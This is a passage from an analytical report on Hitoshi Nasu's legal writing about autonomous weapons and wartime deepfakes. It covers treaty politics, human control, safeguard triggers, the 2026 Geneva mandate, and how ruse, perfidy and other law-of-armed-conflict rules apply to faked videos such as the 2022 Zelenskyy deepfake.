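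Nasu and Korpela also expect a treaty to fail politically. They argue that states regulate weapons only when they share an interest in doing so, and that many of the states investing most heavily in autonomy would stay out. Those that joined would give up technology that might decide a future war. Voting at the United Nations supports much of this. In October 2026 a General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the Convention's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

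Yet the United States is presumably one of the law-abiding states that Nasu and Korpela want to protect, and its own refusal is one reason a treaty looks unattainable. Campaigners also cite the Ottawa treaty of 1997, which banned anti-personnel mines without the United States, Russia or China and, they say, stigmatised the weapon even among states that did not join. That example is weaker now that five states on Russia's border have left the treaty, fearing it put them at a disadvantage. Still, a ban limited to weapons that target people would disadvantage its members less than Nasu and Korpela suppose, because those states could keep autonomous defences against missiles, drones and tanks.

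Finally, Nasu and Korpela argue that a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. Their argument rests partly on the kind of automatic abort function that Nasu discussed for the Hunter 2-S, which would use information from onboard sensors and other drones in a swarm. Drones that fight at close range would also need less explosive. Nasu and Korpela expect these benefits but offer no measurements of them.

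Many of the benefits come from equipment that a ban need not cover. A remotely piloted drone can carry the same camera and the same software for breaking off an attack. Autonomy adds most when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Nasu and Korpela do not consider how often forces use the weapon, which also matters. If a new drone halves the civilian deaths per attack but is so cheap that forces attack three times as often, total civilian deaths rise by half. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, also makes a prediction when she argues that delay itself puts civilians at risk because armed forces are already using the technology (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026).

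### A "hollow notion"

Some governments that oppose a ban still agree that people should keep control over the use of force. Campaigners coined the phrase "meaningful human control" for this early in the debate. In its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026), issued during the November conference in Geneva, the ICRC still urged states to preserve such control.

Nasu calls human control a "hollow notion" in the Lieber Institute's *Nova 2, Legion-X, and the AI Political Declaration* (2023). Nasu thinks diplomats liked the phrase because they could interpret it in many ways, but people who design, buy or deploy a weapon need much more specific guidance. Japan's position in 2019 fits this explanation. Human Rights Watch complained that Japan often stressed the need for meaningful human control but would not support negotiations on a treaty to secure it.

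Nasu compares the debate over human control with the disarmament talks of the 1920s and 1930s, where negotiators tried to restrict offensive weapons and leave defensive ones alone but could not agree which were which. Britain regarded submarines as offensive, while states with small navies saw them as a defence against battleships. Whether a weapon was offensive depended on who was using it and for what, and the negotiators eventually gave up the distinction. The degree of human control also depends on how a weapon is used. A commander may have close control of a drone on a ten-minute flight against a parked tank, but very little control of the same drone when it patrols a town all night.

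Nasu allows that the debate on human control may have been a necessary step, since it showed how complicated regulation would be. Defenders of the debate would say that it also added a requirement that targeting law lacks. Targeting law gives no grounds for objecting to a machine that obeys it better than soldiers do. A rule of human control would still apply to that machine, because the rule is meant to ensure that a person makes the decision and can stop the attack.

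The vagueness is also easier to fix than it was for offensive weapons. In their 2026 report the experts asked states to operate these weapons under responsible human command and control. The measures they listed were suitable limits on the types of target and on the scale, duration and area of an operation, and a way to halt or disable the weapon where feasible. Getting that far took years, and in September 2025 delegates were still debating the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025).

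### Technical parameters and systems of control

Writing in Articles of War in September 2021, Nasu urged diplomats to stop debating definitions, accountability and human control, and to agree instead on technical parameters. These would cover the accuracy of target recognition, the treatment of people who are hors de combat, and safeguard mechanisms, which are built-in functions that stop, divert or disarm a weapon under set conditions.

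The precedents for safeguards come from the law of mines. Under Amended Protocol II to the same Convention, anti-personnel mines must destroy and deactivate themselves unless they lie in marked, protected and monitored areas. At least 90% of the mines must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. Rules dating from 1907 require certain naval mines to become harmless once the force that laid them loses control of them.

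These mine rules are good evidence that diplomats can write engineering requirements into law. They give less support to Nasu's claim that it would be "premature (and unnecessary)" to consider a new binding instrument before the research is done, because the mine requirements are in treaties. Many governments also found the landmine safeguards inadequate, and the year after Amended Protocol II they adopted the Ottawa ban, which has no exemption for self-destructing mines.

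By 2023 Nasu had adopted a broader framework from Australia. In 2019 Australia had suggested that control lies in all the procedures an armed force applies to a weapon from design to use, which it called a system of control. For AI, these procedures would include data management, risk assessment, and testing before purchase, and safeguard mechanisms would become just one part of the system. Nasu concedes that the idea was "broad-brush" when Australia presented it.

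A focus on systems of control gives engineers and procurement officers something to act on, which "meaningful human control" alone does not. But armed forces already have procedures, and unless governments agree on what those procedures must achieve, any government can declare its weapons controlled. Nasu's criticism of human control would then also apply to systems of control.

### Point J and the choice of trigger

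In February 2023 the United States announced the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding guidelines. Under Point J, states should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to respond to unintended behaviour, for example by "disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". Nasu considered what should trigger such a safeguard and found problems with each of the obvious options.

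A time limit is simple, but a weapon's performance may deteriorate well before the limit expires, and a short limit may shut down a weapon that is still working properly. Shutting the weapon down when its operators lose control would defeat much of its purpose, since armed forces want autonomy partly so that a drone can carry on when the enemy disrupts communications. Nasu still cites the naval mines as a precedent, even though loss of control is the trigger that must disarm them. Unintended behaviour, the trigger in Point J, is hard to calibrate because many things, including enemy interference, can make a system malfunction or appear to malfunction.

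Nasu would judge a failure by its consequences. A failure becomes critical when an armed system can no longer identify its targets or tell them from civilians. Legion-X, an Israeli system, controls several drones that can each carry a grenade-sized charge. Nasu thinks states could plausibly demand that it be shut down if it became even slightly worse at either task. A failure to notice an obstacle matters much less for Nova 2, a small drone that maps tunnels and buildings. In a commentary on the Declaration, Shawn Steene and Chris Jenks had also favoured stricter safeguards where the consequences are more serious. Nasu adds that engineers will need metrics that classify failures and match each class to a response.

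This approach works only if the weapon can detect its own failures. Recognition software can mistake a civilian for a fighter with high confidence, in which case the safeguard never activates. A time limit applies even when the software is wrong. The better design is probably a performance trigger backed up by fixed limits on time and area, even if those limits sometimes end a useful mission early.

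### Could Point J become binding?

Forty-six states had endorsed the Declaration when Nasu wrote about it in November 2023, and the number had passed fifty by the end of 2024. Russia and China were not among them. Nasu suggests that Point J might come to bind states because it appears to go beyond existing law. Safeguards against unlawful attacks carry out duties that states already have, but Point J calls for safeguards against unintended behavior, which can occur without breaking any rule.

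One way a state can bind itself legally is by unilateral declaration. In the 1974 Nuclear Tests cases, the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself to stop atmospheric testing because its leaders had publicly said it would. The court required clear and specific terms that showed an intention to be bound. Point J, however, sets out what states "should" do, in a document meant to create no new obligations. Nasu acknowledges both facts, and they seem close to decisive against treating Point J as a binding declaration.

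A later judgment makes the route harder still. In 1986, in a border dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali, a chamber of the court declined to treat a statement by Mali's president as binding, reasoning that the two countries could have made an ordinary agreement if they had wanted one. The states that endorsed the Declaration could also have signed a treaty, but chose a document without legal force.

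Customary law is the more plausible route, though a slow one. If the endorsing states all built similar safeguards into their weapons and came to regard them as legally required, a rule could form that also bound China, Iran and Russia. Nasu thinks this would suit the endorsing states, who may install safeguards anyway. But installing them as good policy wouldn't show that a state feels legally obliged to do so. Outsiders would also struggle to find out what safeguards a weapon's software contains.

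Under the usual doctrine, a new customary rule does not bind a state that persistently objected while the rule was forming. Nasu accepts that China, Iran and Russia could dissent but thinks that widespread practice would still "lend credence" to the claim that their weapons were unlawful. That claim would have little legal force against a state that had objected in time, though it would have some political force. Custom therefore has much the same weakness as a treaty, because states can stay out of it, although they have to object to do so.

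### The Geneva negotiations

Nasu forecast in 2021 that states would probably agree only in broad terms, and in 2023 that a treaty restricting military AI was unlikely. On 4 September 2026 the experts adopted by consensus a set of elements for a future instrument, which define a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

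The lawyer Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), calls the report a significant breakthrough but thinks the definition leaves key questions open. Earlier drafts, including the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) from December, required the components to be "functionally integrated". Without that phrase, Sari argues, a sensor or a data-analysis program might count as part of a weapon merely because it could feed information to one. It might then need a weapons review. That would narrow the gap Nasu found in 2020 for software that is not itself a weapon, although Sari is unsure whether governments intended it. Nasu had not expected debate over definitions to break the stalemate, but it did at least produce an agreed text.

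The Convention's parties then had to decide what to do with the elements. By August more than 70 states, 66 of them parties, had said they were ready to negotiate on that basis, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The United States argued for a non-binding document, which governments could revise easily and apply without waiting for ratification. The main options, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports them, were these:

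| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Final decision | Instrument of undecided legal nature | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

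The parties decide by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. According to Løvold's account for the advocacy group Lex International, at about two o'clock on the final night the experts would still "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions" under the draft. Russia reportedly rejected both phrases, and both had been removed by half past three. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

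Negotiators announced the result before dawn on Saturday 21 November. Under the final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11, the experts will "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. They are to work out how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, which measures would help states implement it, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. Their 2028 report will recommend whether to adopt the text as a binding protocol.

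Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement to hold more talks a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC regretted that governments had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Nasu's forecast about a treaty has held so far. The new mandate also looks much like the 2021 advice, since the experts will start with existing law and practical measures and leave a treaty until later. Governments settled on this mandate because Russia and the United States would accept nothing stronger, though most others had wanted more. The elements agreed in September call for suitable limits on targets, duration and area, but these are still far from precise enough for an engineer to program. The experts'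 first chance to make them more precise is their meeting on 1 March 2027.

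## Does international law restrain deepfakes in war?

Nasu thinks existing law already covers autonomous weapons, but he is much more pessimistic about deepfakes. A deepfake is a video, image or recording made with AI to show people doing or saying things they never did. Nasu set out his view in early 2022 in the Lieber Institute's *Deepfake Technology in the Age of Information Warfare*, arguing that international law leaves "a swath of unregulated space" in which hostile states can use such fakes without liability. Before Russia invaded Ukraine that February, some people speculated that it would film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext. The fake played no major part, but Nasu used the reported plan as a test case.

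### Lies between states

States first tried to regulate false broadcasts in 1936. Parties to the International Convention on the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace must stop transmissions of false information that are "likely to harm good international understanding". A staged Ukrainian atrocity would easily fit that description. But few states joined the convention, and its drafters had radio in mind, so it may not cover videos spread through social media.

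Customary international law forbids every state from coercively interfering in another state's domestic affairs, but coercion is hard to show. If Russia had meant footage of a supposed genocide against Russian speakers to force a change in Ukrainian policy, Nasu thinks the plan could have amounted to intervention. If Russia only wanted to win support at home or stir up unrest in Ukraine, the case is weaker, because states have long spread false information without coercing anyone. Whether such a video is legal could therefore depend on its purpose, which outsiders can rarely prove.

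Nasu saw signs that the threshold for prohibited intervention might be falling. British and American officials had described manipulating another country's elections as prohibited intervention, and one could extend that reasoning to deepfakes that disrupt a political or economic system. But a deepfake works through many viewers, who each decide what to believe and how to act. Nasu agreed with Michael Schmitt that this loose link to any coercive effect makes a deepfake more likely to count as permissible interference.

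A deepfake might violate a state's sovereignty without being coercive. In a Leiden dissertation on subversive disinformation, Smulders distinguishes violations of sovereignty that lack coercive intent from prohibited intervention. Nasu's post does not consider this argument, and not every state would accept it. The United Kingdom denies that sovereignty creates a separate rule for cyber operations.

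Whichever rule applies, the victim must also find out who made the video and connect them to a state. Nasu explains in *Legal Aspects of Grey Zone and Hybrid Threats* (2024) that private conduct generally counts as a state's own only if the people involved exercise governmental authority, depend completely on the state, or act on its instructions or under its direction or control. A government that only makes a general appeal to patriotic hackers is probably not responsible for their fakes.

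The law is much clearer about using a deepfake of an attack as an excuse for war. The right of self-defence depends on an actual armed attack, so a fake video of one does not create that right. Nasu compares such a deepfake to the Mukden incident of 1931, which the Japanese army staged and used as a pretext for invading Manchuria.

This rule prohibits the invasion but not the video. The International Court of Justice left a similar gap in 2024 in Ukraine's case against Russia. It held that accusing a state of genocide in bad faith and acting on that pretext would not in itself breach the duties to prevent and punish genocide.

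### Ruse, perfidy and terror

Even during an armed conflict, most of targeting law does not apply to a deepfake, because the law defines an "attack" as an act of violence. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a non-binding expert study of the law on cyber operations, gives the example of a tweet that falsely reports the rapid spread of a deadly disease to cause panic. Akkuş (2025) recounts in *Deepfakes and the Geneva Conventions* that the experts did not regard the tweet as an attack or the threat of one.

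The duty of constant care is wider because it covers military operations in general. Nasu describes it as a duty of due diligence. Commanders who use a fake in an operation must consider how it may affect civilians and must reduce the harm where feasible.

Eric Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, and Summer Crockett, then a law student there, had already shown how these rules might work in the Lieber Institute's *"Deepfakes" and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020). In their scenario, a commander defending a city receives a deepfake video of his or her own chief of defence staff announcing that the enemy has agreed to surrender. The commander's staff try to confirm this but cannot get through. The soldiers stand down, some civilians leave their shelters to celebrate, and the approaching enemy troops open fire.

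Jensen and Crockett classify this as perfidy, because the defenders held their fire believing that the law protected the approaching troops. The attackers may also have breached the duty of constant care, since the fake drew civilians into the streets. But a faked order that misdirects supplies, or a fake containing false intelligence, would be a lawful ruse. Nasu agrees and cites May 2021, when Israeli forces reportedly spread false news of a ground advance to lure Hamas fighters into tunnels and attack them there.

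A deepfake can be perfidy only if it exploits the enemy's trust in a legal protection, however realistic it is and however many people it kills. A faked order that sends a battalion into an ambush can kill hundreds of soldiers and still be a ruse. Akkuş suggests at one point that such an order could be perfidy, but that stretches the treaty's wording, because the soldiers trusted their general and not a legal protection. Perfidy also requires that someone be killed, injured or captured, so a fake surrender used only to escape would not count.

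Lawyers disagree more about Additional Protocol I's ban on violence, or threats of violence, whose primary purpose is to terrorise civilians. Jensen and Crockett thought that a clip falsely warning of a nuclear attack or a natural disaster might break this rule. The natural disaster seems a poor example, because nobody is threatening violence. Akkuş considers a fake conversation in which a president and a general appear to plan a nuclear strike, and concludes that such a fake would currently be lawful. The ICRC legal advisers Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha (2023) are stricter. In *Foghorns of war*, they say that hacking a network to sound false air-raid alarms could be unlawful if the aim is to keep a city's inhabitants in terror.

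Nasu appears to add another requirement, that the fake must cause death, injury or capture. That requirement is part of the rule against perfidy. The Protocol prohibits the threat itself, so Nasu's wording suggests that the law leaves more deepfakes unregulated than it does.

### The Zelenskyy video

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into the invasion, a minute-long deepfake appeared in which President Volodymyr Zelenskyy seemed to tell Ukrainian soldiers to "lay down your weapons and return to your families", as translated in Entrepreneur's *A deepfake video of Volodymyr Zelenskyy circulates on social networks*. Hackers put it on a Ukrainian news website, and nobody yet knew who had made it, according to Michigan Public (2022). Hackers also breached a broadcast on the television channel Ukraine 24, according to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022).

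Nasu's post does not discuss this video, so the analysis applying the tests to it is this report's own. The analysis assumes that Russian forces were responsible for the video, which the early reports did not establish.

The video was probably not perfidious. It showed Ukraine giving up and contained no claim that Russia had agreed to anything. Soldiers who believed it would have relied on their president's judgement. If they had then surrendered to Russian troops, the law would have protected them, and killing them would have been a war crime with or without the video. The best argument for perfidy concerns a soldier who dropped his rifle and walked home, thinking this made him safe from attack. The faked president told soldiers "I advise you to live", but that falls well short of inviting them to rely on a legal protection.

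In any case, the video fooled nobody, according to Hetzner and Kahn (2022), so it did not produce the result that perfidy requires. It also contained no threat of violence against civilians. The duty of constant care would have required its makers to consider whether civilians might leave their shelters or travel home through the fighting, but a commander could probably have satisfied that duty quite easily. On these assumptions, the video was a lawful ruse.

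The result could have been the opposite if the fake president had announced a ceasefire with Russia and Russian troops had used the lull to kill soldiers who had stopped fighting. The US Army's 1956 field manual called it treacherous to falsely broadcast that the two sides had agreed to an armistice.

### Rules missing from Nasu's account

According to Nasu, a deepfake that is neither perfidious nor meant to terrorise civilians "would otherwise be considered lawful as a ruse of war". This is too broad, because Additional Protocol I permits ruses only if they break no other rule of the law of armed conflict, and Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha list several other rules that a deepfake could break.

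The Third Geneva Convention protects prisoners of war from insults and public curiosity. The rule preserves their dignity and protects them and their families from reprisals, so even genuine footage can violate it. A deepfake of an identifiable prisoner confessing seems an especially clear violation. Costa Rica, in its national position on international law, applies the rule to photographs and videos on social media.

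A party to a conflict must not encourage others to violate the law. A party that released faked footage of a massacre, expecting an allied militia to take revenge on prisoners, would probably breach this rule. The rule on terror protects only civilians, but threatening enemy soldiers that there will be no quarter is also unlawful. A fake that shows aid workers smuggling weapons could break the duty to respect humanitarian personnel if it is likely to provoke violence against them.

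Outside the law of armed conflict, the Genocide Convention of 1948 requires its parties to punish direct and public incitement to genocide, in peace or war, even if no genocide follows. The Rwanda war crimes tribunal convicted a founder of the radio station RTLM of this crime. But the incitement must be direct, and the speaker must intend genocide. Faked atrocity footage that contains no call to kill might not qualify, even if it stirs up hatred.

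These rules restrict much of what a belligerent might do with a deepfake, but none of them prohibits deception as such. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha accept that nothing in the law of armed conflict protects "the truth" or democratic processes. Nasu's claim is therefore strongest for fakes that mislead governments and voters without endangering particular people. John Brown is less critical in his University of Reading thesis, which examines many of the wartime rules. He finds them generally fit for purpose but says they lack modern guidance on how to interpret them.

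Governments have begun to work on such guidance. In 2024 states at the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent expressed concern about the use of digital technology to spread information that would "cause, instigate, or amplify harm" to civilians, according to the ICRC. A group led by Ghana, Luxembourg, Mexico, Switzerland and the ICRC then drafted a document on digital technology in armed conflict and published it on 1 April 2026. Zhou (2026), in *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict*, lists the spread of unlawful information among the issues under discussion and says that AI-generated content increases the risk but does not change the legal framework.

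Disinformation does not seem to be high on the agenda, though. The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026), a July working paper for a parallel UN process, sets out six priorities, none of which is disinformation. Its section on AI is about cyber operations.

### When a fake hides the war

The wartime rules apply only if an armed conflict exists, and a deepfake can conceal that one exists. Nasu gives the example of a state that sends special forces across a border and circulates false images to make their raids look like the work of local insurgents.

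In an October 2024 Lieber Institute post, *Hybrid Threats and Grey Zone Conflict Symposium*, Nasu explains the legal consequences. When an armed group fights a government, the conflict is international only if a foreign state has overall control of the group, which means helping to plan its operations as well as funding or equipping it. Otherwise, there is an armed conflict only if the group is organised and the violence is protracted. Below that threshold, the government must rely on law enforcement. Soldiers in an armed conflict may attack enemy fighters on sight, whereas police may generally use only the minimum force needed to stop the threat. A government deceived by the false images could send police against special forces.

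The fake does not change which law applies, because that depends on the facts, as does the right of self-defence. The raid is part of an international armed conflict even while everyone believes the images. But the defending government lacks evidence, and even if it guesses correctly, it may hold back for fear of escalation.

In a 2024 chapter, Nasu argues that the grey zone comes from the structure of international law, not from gaps in it. This is in tension with his 2022 claim of an "unregulated space". Courts developed the legal thresholds separately, and the thresholds do not fit together. A state may control a militia closely enough to make a conflict international, but not closely enough to be responsible for what the militia does. Both of Nasu's claims can be true, since there are few rules on lying, while the many rules on classifying conflicts are poorly coordinated.

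Deepfakes probably make this problem worse, but it can arise without them. In November 2018 the Russian coast guard captured the crews of three Ukrainian naval ships near the Kerch Strait. Russia charged the sailors as criminals and denied them prisoner-of-war status without needing a fake video. It released them in an exchange the following September.

### Removal, prosecution and exposure

Nasu doubts that governments can achieve much by removing deepfakes. Removal seldom changes what people already believe and can draw more attention to the video. Criminal penalties may deter private citizens but do little when a foreign state sponsors the fake.

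Nasu was more hopeful about releasing intelligence. Before the invasion, the Biden administration published what it knew of Russia's plans, which arguably made it harder for Russia to create a pretext. Ukraine responded similarly to the Zelenskyy video. Officials had warned of such fakes for weeks, and Zelenskyy quickly posted a reply telling Russian soldiers to go home. Facebook also removed the video, as reported in The Independent's *Facebook removes 'deepfake' video of Ukrainian president*. But the fake was crude, so its failure is weak evidence of how well these measures would work against a good one.

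The Philippines has tried exposure for longer, releasing video of its confrontations with Chinese ships in the South China Sea, where Chinese sources have portrayed Philippine forces as the aggressors. Aurel Sari, writing in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Indo-Pacific Volume* (2026), finds that the footage won international support, including a G7 declaration in March 2025, but did not stop China from stepping up its operations.

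Exposure also works only if people trust the evidence. According to The Cipher Brief's *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine*, Iran appears to use deepfakes less to persuade anyone of a particular story than to convince audiences that nothing can be known. Wrongdoers can then dismiss genuine footage as fake, a benefit that the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Robert Chesney call the "liar's dividend". Jensen and Crockett's proposals for watermarks and authenticated platforms address this problem more directly, by helping a government prove that its own footage is real. The commander in their scenario needed that kind of check on the order to stand down.
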